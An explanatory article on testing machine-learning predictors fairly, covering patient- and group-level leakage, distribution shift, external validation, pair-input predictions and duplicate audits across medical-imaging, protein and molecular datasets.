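# Testing learned predictors on separate datasets: overlap, leakage, distribution shift and claims of generalisation

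## Why a random split is not enough

A learned predictor is a model that has been fitted to labelled examples and outputs a label, score or quantity for a new input. One might estimate from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. Another might estimate whether a molecule is toxic, or whether a chatbot user is asking for something harmful. Developers want to know how well a predictor will do on inputs that nobody has labelled yet, so they test it on labelled examples that they did not use to fit it.

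Developers usually divide one dataset into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, then use the validation set to choose among versions of the model, for instance between settings of the learning algorithm. They hold back the test set until the end and use it to calculate the score they report. Machine-learning researchers reserve the term "validation set" for the data used in tuning, while clinical researchers use "validation" to mean measuring performance.

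Developers commonly split the data at random, and the resulting score often makes the model look better than it is. In medicine, models generally perform worse on data from elsewhere than on data held back from the original dataset, according to the survey of earlier work in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026). This drop has two quite different causes, and a random split hides both.

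### What a held-out score estimates

A flexible model fits accidents of its training data as well as real patterns, so its score on those data is too high. Holding data out solves this one problem well. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated the inflated scores with the records of 20,207 patients in a trauma care trial. They predicted death within 28 days from 14 variables, ten of them pure noise, and fitted models to 500 resampled subsets of the records at a range of sizes. They then scored each model on the data used to fit it. With small subsets the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, whereas a model fitted to all the records scored 0.815.

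The measure used in that experiment is the AUC, which clinical researchers also call the c statistic. It is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on order, it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated predictor assigns a group of patients a 30% risk of disease, about 30% of them have it. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged but make the predictor badly calibrated.

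The case for a held-out score rests on a short piece of statistics. Let *P* be the distribution that produces pairs of inputs *x* and labels *y*, let *f* be the finished predictor, and let *L* measure the error on one entry. The quantity of interest is the expected error on a new entry:

R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P

The average error over the test set is an unbiased estimate of R(f) if every test entry is drawn from *P* and the test entries did not influence *f*, directly or indirectly. If the entries are also independent of one another, the standard error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. For example, an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 entries has a standard error of a little under one percentage point.

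A random split ensures that training and test entries come from the same distribution *P*, but *P* reflects whatever process produced the dataset, which may not resemble the intended use. The split also cannot make entries independent if they were already related.

### Ten images of each patient

Suppose a hospital's dataset contains 10 X-rays of each patient, and the developers hold out 20% of the images at random. For each test image, an average of 7.2 of the patient's other nine images are in the training set. The chance that all nine were held out too is 0.2 to the power 9, or about one in two million. With 10,000 patients, the test set has 20,000 images, and the expected number showing a patient with no images in the training set is 0.01. Even with only two images per patient, 80% of test images have their partner in the training set.

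No image occurs twice in this design, so a check for duplicate files would find nothing. Yet a predictor could do well by recognising a patient's ribcage or pacemaker and reproducing the diagnosis that went with it. If all images of a patient carry the same label, a program that copies the label of the most similar training image could score almost perfectly without having learned to detect pneumonia, and it might do no better than guessing on new patients.

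The entity here is the patient, who can appear in several entries. This split has no overlap of images but almost complete overlap of patients, so anyone claiming zero overlap has to specify which kind they mean. Assigning all of a patient's images to the same side prevents patient overlap. Proteins and molecules can be related to different degrees, so they need a similarity-based split, which keeps similar entries on the same side as well as identical ones.

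Sharing patients between training and test sets is a form of data leakage, in which training or evaluation uses information that would not be available in the intended use and that can inflate the measured score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns a population with the same dependence. For example, if doctors will use a predictor only to follow patients whose earlier scans were in its training data, testing it on further scans of those patients is fair.

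Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four come from a poor separation of the data:

- having no test set at all
- pre-processing training and test data together
- selecting input variables on both together
- leaving duplicates across the split

A fifth is the use of an illegitimate variable, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. In the remaining three, the test set does not match the claim because it predates the training data, is not independent of it, or is an unrepresentative sample.

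Kapoor and Narayanan's survey gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields. Together the reviews had found errors in 294 papers, and every review reported leakage. The list on their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024. One review on the list, of satellite imaging, found dependence between training and test sets in all 17 papers it examined, and another, in molecular biology, found it in 42 of 59. Kapoor and Narayanan present their total as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. Jerdee (2025) later supported this in *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, using language models to filter 5 million papers down to 1,000 and doubling the number of papers known to be affected.

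Such counts do not measure how much each error inflates a score. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured this by running clean and leaky versions of the same workflow on 2,047 tabular datasets. Rescaling the variables on the full dataset, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed the AUC by less than 0.005. Choosing among model configurations by their test scores added 0.040 on average. The effect of duplicated rows increased with the model's capacity to store individual cases. It was smallest for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, and largest for decision trees, and it exceeded 0.07 in extreme settings. Roth leaves open whether the same ranking holds for images and text, where near-duplicates (entries that are not identical but carry almost the same information) are a more obvious concern.

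### How separately collected datasets differ

Splitting by patient would fix the hospital's test, but every image in it would still come from one hospital. Distribution shift is any difference between training and testing in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. This distribution factors as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and each common kind of shift is a change in one of these factors.

The inputs may change while their relation to the labels stays fixed. A second hospital may have a different case mix, with older patients or more borderline cases. A larger share of borderline cases can lower the AUC even if the predictor is as good as before on each type of patient, because such cases are harder to rank.

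The label frequencies may change while the images within each class look the same. Suppose an image has features that are nine times as common among pneumonia patients as among others. At a hospital where 10% of patients have pneumonia, the odds for this patient are 1 to 9 multiplied by 9, which gives a probability of 50%. Where only 1% have it, the odds are 1 to 99 multiplied by 9, which gives a probability of about 8%. A predictor fitted at the first hospital will still give 50% at the second. Its AUC is unchanged, since the scores within each class have the same distribution, but its calibration is poor. Collins and colleagues observe that models which perform poorly at validation more often fail on calibration than on ranking.

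Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If the second hospital records pneumonia only after a laboratory test, the same image can have a different label there, and more data from the first hospital will not help.

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) gave an early measurement of how much worse image classifiers can perform on a new dataset. The study trained classifiers for "car" and "person" on each of six image collections and tested each classifier on all six. It scored them by average precision, which approaches 100 as images containing the object move to the top of the ranking; guessing would score about 5 in the classification test. For cars, the average was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they did not. The size of the drop varied widely, with scores falling from 96.9 to 26.7 for classifiers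 trained on Caltech-101 but only from 35.2 to 32.6 for those trained on PASCAL VOC. Some scores rose. A "person" classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet's own test images and averaged 33.9 on the other five collections, two of which were much easier.

Torralba and Efros suspected several causes: collections favour particular scenes, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, labellers disagree about what a word covers, and the images used as examples of "not a car" vary between collections. To show how distinctive the collections were, they trained a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

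Larger and more varied collections have not made it harder to tell which dataset an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern network to do this for three web-scale datasets, and it reached 84.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3%. As a control, they drew several "datasets" at random from a single one. The network then had no general pattern to learn and could only memorise which image belonged where. The two sides of a random split are also random samples from one dataset, so they lack the systematic differences that usually exist between separately collected datasets.

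Researchers disagree about how deep such differences go. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) attributed much of the separability to the images' original resolution, which leaves traces even after resizing to a common format. When they grouped images by content, the match with the source datasets dropped to near chance. Their result makes a network's ability to tell datasets apart weaker evidence that the datasets show different things. Traces of image processing can still be a problem when testing a predictor, because they can act as shortcuts, features that predict the label in the benchmark but not in the intended use.

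Data distributions also shift over time. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, Roth attributed an average AUC inflation of 0.023 to ignoring the order of events. Random cross-validation could not have revealed this inflation, because shuffling the rows discards that order.

### Reproducibility and transportability

Clinical researchers have long distinguished internal validation from external validation. Internal validation uses data held out from the development dataset, either by a single split or by cross-validation, in which each of several portions serves in turn as the test set. External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on a relevant dataset that was not used to develop it. Collins and colleagues say that calling the two parts of a random split "independent" is a misnomer, even when no patient is in both, because they come from the same source. They also warn that researchers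 can repeat a random split until they get a result they like.

A second pair of terms, reproducibility and transportability, describes what the test is meant to establish. Reproducibility is the ability to predict accurately for new cases from the same population, and transportability is the ability to do so in a different but related one. Machine-learning researchers use "in-distribution generalisation" and "out-of-distribution generalisation" in much the same sense. Alpers and Westphal, following a 1999 article by Justice, Covinsky and Berlin, hold that internal validation assesses reproducibility and external validation assesses transportability. Collins and colleagues treat the matter as a continuum. On their view, an external validation still tests reproducibility if the outside patients closely resemble the original ones, even if the data were collected separately. Their usage is safer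 because the label "external" then implies nothing about how different the data were.

External tests have become more common. In a keyword count, Alpers and Westphal found one abstract describing an external test in 2001 and 604 in 2025, or 13.9% of that year's publications on clinical prediction models. Practice varies by speciality. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review of 169 studies, found 17 with validation at another place or institution, four with an independent external cohort, and 136 with no clearly identifiable holdout or external test.

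Collins and colleagues think a new model may not need an immediate external test if the development data are large and represent the target population, and the internal validation was sound. They think journals that insist on one encourage small, unrepresentative tests done only to meet the requirement.

### Two changes in one test

When developers test a predictor at a second hospital, the test data usually no longer shares patients with the training data, and its distribution also changes. The score is typically lower than before, but the developers can't tell from that one number which change lowered it.

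Loose terminology adds to the confusion. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage covers both shared patients and a test set from the wrong region. The label "external" is also unreliable. Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues (2026), in *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, read 80 studies of AI and antimicrobial resistance in full and found that 8.8% used "external validation" to describe a random split of one dataset. They favoured externally validated work when selecting studies, so this was not a sample of the field's weakest papers.

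The hospital example shows that the two changes can come apart.

| Test data | Patients shared with training | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of the images | Nearly all | Same |
| All images of a random 20% of patients | None | Same |
| A second hospital that receives referrals from the first | Some | Different |
| A hospital abroad with no patients in common | None | Different |

The second row removes the overlap and keeps the distribution the same, so a fall in score from the first row suggests that the predictor was recognising patients. Comparing the two rows is a first step towards dividing a larger fall into its parts. In the third row, the scanners, staff and case mix are new, but some of the patients also appear in the training data. This overlap can raise the score and hide part of the fall caused by the shift. Two chemical databases that draw on the same journals,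 or two image collections that draw on the same websites, can overlap in the same way.

Testing a model in a new place does not always reduce its performance, either. Collins and colleagues describe a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients, built on data from 74,944 people across the United Kingdom. Its developers left out one region at a time, fitted the model on the rest and tested it on the omitted region. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 each time.

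## Deciding what must not be shared and choosing the outside dataset

Developers should decide what they want to claim before they split any data or look for an outside dataset. The claims "works on new images", "works on new patients", "works at new hospitals" and "works in later years" each require test data that is new in a different respect.

| Claim | Must not be on both sides | May be on both sides |
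|---|---|---|
| Works on new images of known patients | Images and their near-duplicates | Patients, hospitals |
| Works on new patients | Patients | Hospitals |
| Works on new families of proteins | Groups of similar proteins | Laboratories |
| Works at new hospitals | Hospitals, and any patients they have in common | Years |
| Works in later years | Periods, with all training data from the earlier one | Hospitals, and returning patients if users will see them too |

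The rows correspond to five levels of independence: entry, entity, group or family, collection site, and period. Independence at one level does not guarantee it at another. Next year's images from the same hospital, for example, will include returning patients. A split can also be stricter than the claim requires, in which case the developers give up data to measure performance on a harder task than the one they care about.

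### Slices of the same brain

Splitting a dataset by entry only stops developers from testing on copies of the training data. *Progression-Aware and Explainable CNN–Transformer Framework for Multiclass Alzheimer’s Disease Staging Using MRI* (2026), which classifies two-dimensional slices of brain scans by stage of disease, describes its evaluation as leakage-free. Its protocol splits the data before rotating, flipping or cropping any slices, so an altered copy always stays on the same side of the split as the original. The protocol does not ensure that different slices of one brain stay together, and the paper instead assumes that slices are independent of one another.

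Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* how badly this assumption can fail. They trained the same network on scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people from the public OASIS collection, splitting the slices into training and test sets in two ways. When they split the slices at random, the network classified 94% of test slices correctly. When they kept all of a person's slices in the same set, accuracy was 66%. The accuracy of two other networks fell from 97% to 66% and from 99% to 69%.

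Yagis and colleagues then gave each person a random label, so the labels carried no information about the disease. Accuracy was still about 95% with the split by slice, but about 50% with the split by person, so the networks must have been recognising individual brains. The inflation was larger in small datasets. With only 34 people, accuracy was about 99% with the split by slice and between 54% and 57% with the split by person. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted heavily under the split by person, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

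*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 studies and presents the fall from 94% to 66% as its clearest demonstration of leakage. The six studies with a high risk of leakage reported accuracies of 95–99%, while the 27 that confirmed a split by person reported 66–90%. This contrast is weaker evidence than the experiment by Yagis and colleagues, because the studies also differed in their data and methods. Only two of the 44 met all three of the review's criteria: a split by person, a test on an independent dataset, and control for confounders such as age, sex and scanner.

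Splitting data by person seems to be becoming more common. Young and colleagues found that 71% of studies from 2022–2023 did so, compared with 33% from 2016–2019, though the earlier period had only three studies. A later review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026), found that about 31% of studies used slices or patches of scans, and that few of those using them with convolutional networks reported whether they had split by person. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024) found the same problem with brain-wave data, where researchers commonly divide one person's recording into segments and put them on both sides of the split.

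### When a dataset does not identify the patient

Many public datasets, including collections of cervical-cell images, do not record which patient each entry came from, so they cannot be split by patient. The creators of these collections cropped thousands of single cells from far fewer microscope images, then released the crops as separate files. Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, measured what happens when crops from the same parent image land on both sides of a split.

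The SIPaKMeD dataset has 4,049 crops from 966 microscope fields, and CRIC has 11,534 crops from 400 slides. With a random 80:20 split of the crops, 92.6% of SIPaKMeD's test crops and 99.97% of CRIC's had at least one sibling, a crop from the same field or slide, in the training set. Keeping siblings on the same side of the split lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 96.2% on SIPaKMeD and from 90.5% to 78.4% on CRIC. Even the smaller drop matters, because it means the random split had missed about a quarter of the errors.

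A lower score after splitting by parent does not prove leakage, because such a split draws the same number of training crops from fewer parents, and the reduced variety could produce a worse model. Ghosh and colleagues separated the two explanations on SIPaKMeD by fixing the number of training crops and parents and changing only whether the training set included siblings of the test crops. Including siblings raised accuracy by 1.73 percentage points, while adding 43% more parents, none shared with the test set, made no difference. They did not repeat this experiment on CRIC, so they describe its 12-point gap as consistent with leakage but do not attribute all of it to leakage.

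They also tried two ways to detect the problem without making a new split, but neither can replace a split by parent. A simple classifier could identify a crop's parent from the networks' internal features, but erasing most of this information left the inflation unchanged, so its presence did not show that the networks were using it. Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction looked alike for models with and without leakage.

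Splitting by parent image may not separate patients. Two slides may come from the same woman, and a split by slide can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Ghosh and colleagues recommend splitting at the highest-level unit that the dataset identifies and reporting the share of test entries with a sibling in training. The claim of generalisation should then name that unit. If the developers can separate only slides, they have tested the predictor on new slides, possibly from patients whose other slides were in the training set.

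### Families, sites and periods

Many proteins descend from a common ancestor, so splitting them by identifier would leave many test proteins with a close relative in training. To address this, *GRIMM* (Babjac and Hoarfrost, 2026) clusters enzymes at a threshold of 50% shared amino-acid sequence and, for each class of enzyme function, assigns whole clusters to training, validation or testing. A claim of generalisation based on such a split needs to include the threshold, because a model may pass a test with no shared proteins but fail one with no shared clusters at 50%.

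Splitting a multi-hospital dataset by patient usually puts patients from every hospital in both the training and test sets. To support a claim about new hospitals, developers must hold out whole hospitals or find data from elsewhere. In the review by Young and colleagues, seven of the 44 Alzheimer's studies tested on an independent dataset, and the share stayed between 15% and 20% over the years. The study they single out as a benchmark used four cohorts and reported 82% accuracy, well below the scores from studies with a high risk of leakage.

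To test a claim about how a model performs in later years, developers choose a cut-off date and use no information from after it in development. Splitting the data by patient does not ensure this, because it can put patients from 2024 in the training set and patients from 2019 in the test set. Yagis and colleagues warn that information can leak from the future to the past when a dataset follows the same people over time. The cut-off applies to labels as well as inputs. Suppose doctors scanned a patient in 2019 and revised the diagnosis in 2022. To estimate how well a model finished in 2020 would have performed, developers should train it with the original diagnosis, since nobody had the revised one yet.

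### Predictions about pairs

Some predictors take a pair of entities as input, for example to estimate whether a drug binds to a protein or whether two proteins interact. A test pair can be new even though both of its members appear in other training pairs, so having no shared pairs is a weak guarantee that the datasets are separate.

Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted test pairs of proteins into three classes by whether both, one or neither of the proteins had appeared in training. They tested seven methods on yeast and human data and found that performance differed significantly between the classes. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* (2016) reported differences of a typical size for a later method on the same yeast data, with an AUC of 0.82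 when both proteins had appeared in training, 0.62 when one had, and 0.61 when neither had. Ordinary cross-validation also gave 0.82.

The cross-validation score matched the score for the easiest class because the test sets contained almost nothing else. Park and Marcotte found that pairs with two familiar proteins made up more than 99% of each randomly chosen test set, but only 19.2% of all 240.8 million possible pairs of human proteins. Another 49.2% had one familiar member and 31.6% had none. These shares follow from about 44% of human proteins having reliable interaction data (0.438 squared is 0.192). A developer who intends to search all human protein pairs would therefore be relying on a score that applies to less than a fifth of them.

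Holding out entities on both sides of the pair leaves many measurements unused. If 100 drugs and 50 proteins have a measurement for each of the 5,000 pairs, holding out 20% of the drugs and 20% of the proteins leaves 3,200 pairs for training and 200 for testing. The other 1,600 pairs each combine a held-out entity with a training entity, so they can't be used in either set.

| | 40 training proteins | 10 held-out proteins |
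|---|---|---|
| **80 training drugs** | 3,200 pairs for training | 800 pairs with a new protein |
| **20 held-out drugs** | 800 pairs with a new drug | 200 pairs with both new |

The strict test has 200 pairs, or 4% of the data. Another 1,600 pairs combine a drug or protein seen in training with a held-out one. These pairs cannot be used for training, because the model would then see held-out drugs and proteins, and they do not belong in the strict test either. A random 20% split would have discarded nothing and provided 1,000 test pairs, but in almost all of them both the drug and the protein would also have appeared in training.

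Developers can still use the 1,600 pairs as two further tests, one for new drugs and one for new proteins. Park and Marcotte recommend reporting each class separately, which gives three scores for protein pairs and four for drug-protein pairs, where it matters which member is new. The most important score depends on the intended use. *Deep Learning Methods for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer* (Partin, Brettin and colleagues, 2022) lists uses ranging from recommending treatments for individual patients to developing new drugs. A doctor choosing among existing drugs needs a model that works for known drugs and new tumours, while a chemist assessing a new compound needs one that works for new drugs.

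### What remained of the protein-interaction results

Reported accuracies for models that predict protein interactions from amino-acid sequences alone have typically been 95–99%. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) retrained six deep-learning models on seven public datasets to find out why. They suspected that a model could score well without learning the biology, either by learning which proteins usually have positive labels, whatever the partner, or by copying the labels of similar proteins in the training data.

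The first of these could account for most of the score in some datasets. In one human dataset, 87% of the positive test pairs and 86% of the negative ones involved a protein whose training pairs almost all had the same label as the test pair. A program that got all of those right and guessed the rest at random would be correct on about 93% of pairs (86.5% plus half of the remaining 13.5%), which is close to what most of the models scored.

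Bernett and colleagues then replaced the real partners in the positive training pairs with random ones, preserving each protein's expected number of partners. This made the training data biologically meaningless, yet accuracy on the real test pairs still reached 97% in the best case. Finally, they divided the proteins into two blocks that resembled each other as little as possible, trained on pairs within one block and tested on pairs within the other. Every model performed at or near chance level.

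The last experiment roughly halved the training data, but a control suggests that performance collapsed because the training and test pairs no longer shared proteins. In the control, the researchers trained models on sets of about the same size, made of pairs that combined a protein from each block. These sets shared proteins with the test pairs, and performance was mostly excellent.

The group released a "gold standard" dataset whose parts share no proteins and have little similarity to each other. The best of the original models achieved 56% accuracy on it, where guessing gives 50%. In *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction*, Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025) replaced the models' inputs with representations from ESM-2, a network pretrained on large numbers of protein sequences. Accuracy rose to about 65% whichever architecture they used. The gain seems real,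 though pretraining can introduce its own overlap.

A year later, the top score on the gold standard had not changed much. *Dual Cross-Attention Network for Hierarchical Feature Fusion in Protein-Protein Interaction Prediction* (2026) presents a model that scores 98.6% on randomly split yeast pairs and 64.3% on the gold standard. The datasets cover different species, so overlap may not explain the whole difference. The gold standard also has some leakage. An *Addendum* (2026) to the paper on DataSAIL, a splitting algorithm, reports a leakage score of 0.364 for the gold standard and 0.047 for DataSAIL's split of the data.

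Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) argue in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* that requiring every entity in the test set to be new is often impractical. Some methods learn from the network of known associations and have no information about an entity outside it. The requirement also loses more data as the number of entities in each combination grows. If a model takes two drugs and a type of cell, and the developers hold out 20% of each input independently, only 0.8% of the combinations will consist entirely of new entities, and 48% will be usable for neither training nor the strict test.

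Their alternative keeps familiar entities in the test set but selects the pairs so that each entity has roughly as many positive labels as negative ones. A model that has only learned which drugs tend to have positive labels then does no better than chance. On a conventional test of drug–protein models, simple baselines that ignored one member of the pair had performed about as well as sophisticated models. On the balanced test, the baselines fell to near chance, and the sophisticated models' performance also dropped sharply. The balanced test is a good way to find out whether a model has learned anything about combinations, but it cannot support a claim about new drugs because the test drugs were in the training data.

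### Choosing the outside dataset

Once developers know what has to be new, they can look for a dataset that provides it and otherwise resembles the intended use. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, advise matching the population, the setting and the moment of prediction. For example, a model used before an operation to predict whether the patient will survive must not use measurements taken during the operation, even if the outside dataset contains them. UK Biobank, a large and popular health database, covers only people aged 40 to 69, so it can't show how a model intended for all adults would perform on younger or older people. The dataset also has to be large enough to estimate the model's performance precisely.

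The labels must mean the same thing in both datasets, which can be hard to check. In protein data, "non-interacting" can mean that an experiment found no interaction, that no database lists one, or that the two proteins normally occupy different parts of the cell. Bernett and colleagues cite earlier work showing that negatives of the last kind make the task considerably easier. A model's accuracy could therefore rise or fall on an outside dataset merely because that dataset's creators chose negatives differently. Similarly, a dataset that labels rude language would be a poor test of a classifier that detects attempts to trick a language model, even if the classifier's training data and the outside dataset both call their positive class "harmful".

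Riley and colleagues recommend questions from PROBAST, a tool for assessing bias in prediction studies. One is whether the definition of the outcome excludes the model's inputs. If a symptom is both an input and part of the diagnosis, it can inflate the score on the outside dataset as well as on the original one.

Test data can be collected more or less independently of the data used to fit a model. Riley and colleagues illustrate their guide with a model of death after a heart attack, which they fitted to 2,188 patients from the western United States and tested on 38,642 other patients from the same clinical trial. Their second example is a model of breast-cancer recurrence, fitted to patients in a Rotterdam study and tested on 686 patients from a German study group. The heart-attack test is far larger, so it estimates performance more precisely. But the breast-cancer test is better evidence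 of how a model performs when other people collect the data, because the German study was organised separately.

Developers also need to know which patient, laboratory or document each entry came from, and when. Without this information, they have to search for duplicates by content, which may miss some shared entities. Compilations need particular care. For example, HIPPIE, the source of the positive pairs in the protein-interaction gold standard, combines ten public databases. Anyone who trained a model on one of those databases and tested it on HIPPIE would be testing partly on the training data.

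The remaining task is to measure how much the outside data differ from the training data. Riley and colleagues endorse this to clarify whether a test concerns reproducibility or transportability. Babjac and Hoarfrost did it for enzymes by comparing every training sequence with every test sequence. They then trained CLEAN, an existing model that predicts an enzyme's function. They scored it by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the model's predictions that are correct with the share of true functions it finds.

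| Test set | Mean similarity to training data, where sequences could be aligned | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out clusters with functions seen in training | 38.8% | 0.859 |
| New-392, an outside dataset | 33.2% | 0.570 |
| Held-out clusters with functions absent from training | 31.8% | 0.619 |
| Price-149, an outside dataset | 30.0% | 0.323 |

The scores broadly fall as similarity falls, but the middle two rows are out of order, so mean similarity is only a rough guide to difficulty. An average over all pairs can also mislead because a test enzyme with one near-identical relative in training may be easy to classify even if it resembles none of the other training enzymes. The similarity of each test entry to its nearest training entry is usually more informative.

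Riley and colleagues observe that most external validations use whatever data are already available or easy to collect locally. Such data may not test a model for its intended use. Thirty of the 44 Alzheimer's studies used data from ADNI, a research project whose participants Young and colleagues describe as predominantly North American, well educated and white. Suppose developers train a model to separate ADNI's Alzheimer's patients from its healthy volunteers, then test it on patients and volunteers from another research project. They could truthfully report an external validation with nobody in both datasets. But the test would not show how well the model works in a memory clinic, where patients are already forgetful and doctors need to know which of them have Alzheimer's disease and which have something else.

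Before obtaining the data, the developers can write down the exact claim that a good result would justify. Here it would be "separates diagnosed patients from healthy volunteers in a second research project". If that is not what the clinic needs to know, they can narrow their claim or collect new data. Riley and colleagues note that new data cost more and take longer, but make it easier to get the quality right.

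## Finding entries that two datasets share

Once developers have chosen an outside dataset, they need to find out whether it shares entries or entities with the training data. The two can overlap heavily even if they have different names, creators and countries of origin. An audit has five steps:

1. Read the provenance of both datasets to learn where their entries came from.
2. Put identifiers, such as patient numbers or molecular codes, into a standard form and match them.
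3. Compare exact hashes, which are short codes computed from an entry's contents, to find identical copies.
4. Search for near-duplicates with a similarity measure that suits the type of data.
5. Trace entries back to patients, authors or other entities, and look for entities on both sides.

The easiest steps come first, and their results help with the later ones. For example, running a similarity measure on copies the developers already know about shows what score it gives a true duplicate.

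The main example here is *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, October 2026), an audit of three public collections of brain MRI scans. Researchers in this field routinely report accuracies above 98%. The group had planned an ordinary test of generalisation between datasets, but changed course when they found that most of one dataset was also in another. The largest collection, Nickparvar, has an official split of 5,600 training and 1,600 test images, showing three types of tumour or none. SARTAJ has 3,264 images in the same four classes, and Navoneel has 253 images labelled only "tumour" or "no tumour". As a control, the group ran the same checks on a collection of children's chest X-rays.

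### Reading the provenance

According to its documentation, the Nickparvar dataset combines two other datasets, SARTAJ and Br35H, with scans from figshare, a repository for research data. Anyone planning to train on Nickparvar and test on SARTAJ could have predicted an overlap from this description alone. Vangala and colleagues observe that papers using Nickparvar and SARTAJ as "two datasets" do not appear to account for the overlap.

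The connection can also run through several compilations. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, give the example of LiTS, a set of liver scans. Two compilations included LiTS, and a third later absorbed both. The group found at least 118,487 pairs of duplicates among 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. A general-purpose search found 56,051 of the pairs, fewer than half. The group found the rest by manually tracing overlaps and adapting the search to particular datasets.

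Documentation can also be misleading. The description of BDNeuro-MRI, a set of 5,941 brain scans, gives a hospital in Bangladesh as the source. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) found that 71.8% of the images in BDNeuro-MRI were near-duplicates of images in the Nickparvar dataset. The remaining steps are therefore necessary even when two datasets appear to have independent origins.

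### Identifiers and exact copies

Two databases may record the same entity differently. One might list a drug as a salt and the other as the neutral molecule, and either form can be written as text in several ways. The filter in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) removes salts, neutralises charges and converts each molecule to a standard InChIKey, a code computed from its structure. It rejects a whole file if the file contains more than 5% of the test molecules, because that much overlap suggests a common source.

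Developers also have to decide which differences between molecules matter when matching entries. The first block of an InChIKey records only how the atoms are connected, while the full key also covers stereochemistry, their arrangement in space. In *STAR-VAE* (2025), 71.18% of one test set matched on the full key and 71.19% on the first block, so the choice made almost no difference. Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, ignored stereochemistry because spatial variants of a molecule nearly always had the same label in that benchmark, so a model could copy the label from one variant to another. They found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and validation sets.

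Overlap is worth calculating separately for each class, because a low overall figure can hide a large overlap in one of them. *When Does Context Help?* (2026) compares training data from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, with DUD-E, a benchmark that mixes molecules active against a protein with presumed inactive "decoys". Across ten proteins, the share of active molecules that were also in the training data ranged from 1.2% to 99.1% and averaged 50%. For decoys it averaged 0.08%. A model could therefore predict activity from whether a molecule resembled one it was trained on. With 50 decoys for every active molecule, those averages would give an overall overlap of only about 1%.

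Exact hashes find copies that have no identifier. In SARTAJ's official split, 88 of the 394 test images were byte-for-byte identical to a training image. But changing a single byte changes the hash, so saving an image again is enough to hide the copy. Hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file ignores differences in the file header. For time series, *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) describes replacing every missing value with the same fixed value before hashing, so that identical padding produces identical hashes.

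Entries that match exactly do not always represent the same entity. Some researchers turn programs into pictures and train image classifiers to recognise malware. Each picture in one such dataset, Virus-MNIST, shows only the first kilobyte of a program. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) points out that different programs with the same first kilobyte therefore produce identical pictures.

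### A hash that flagged clean data

Nickparvar's test set contained no byte-identical copies of training images, so Vangala and colleagues searched for near-duplicates. They first tried a perceptual hash, which gives similar codes to images that look similar. Theirs summarised the coarse pattern of light and dark in 64 bits, and they counted two images as a match if their codes differed by at most five bits, a common threshold. This flagged 63% of Nickparvar's test images, but it also flagged 93% of the test images in the chest X-ray control, where neither file hashes nor pixel comparisons found any duplicates. All the images in such a collection show the same part of the body in nearly the same pose, so the hash gave similar codes to different images.

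They replaced the hash with a direct comparison of pixels. They shrank each image to 64 × 64 grey pixels, subtracted the average brightness and scaled the result to unit length. The inner product of two such images is their correlation ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1. Uniform changes in brightness or contrast do not affect it, and recompressing the file has little effect. They compared every test image with every training image and defined the leak rate at a threshold τ as

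λ(τ) = (number of test images *x* for which the largest ρ(*x*, *x′*) over all training images *x′* is at least τ) / (number of test images)

At a threshold of τ = 0.98, 460 of Nickparvar's 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. The rate was 65.7% for SARTAJ and zero for the chest X-rays. The group also tried thresholds from 0.90 to 0.995. Raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.995 reduced the Nickparvar count only from 460 to 432, so few of the matches were borderline.

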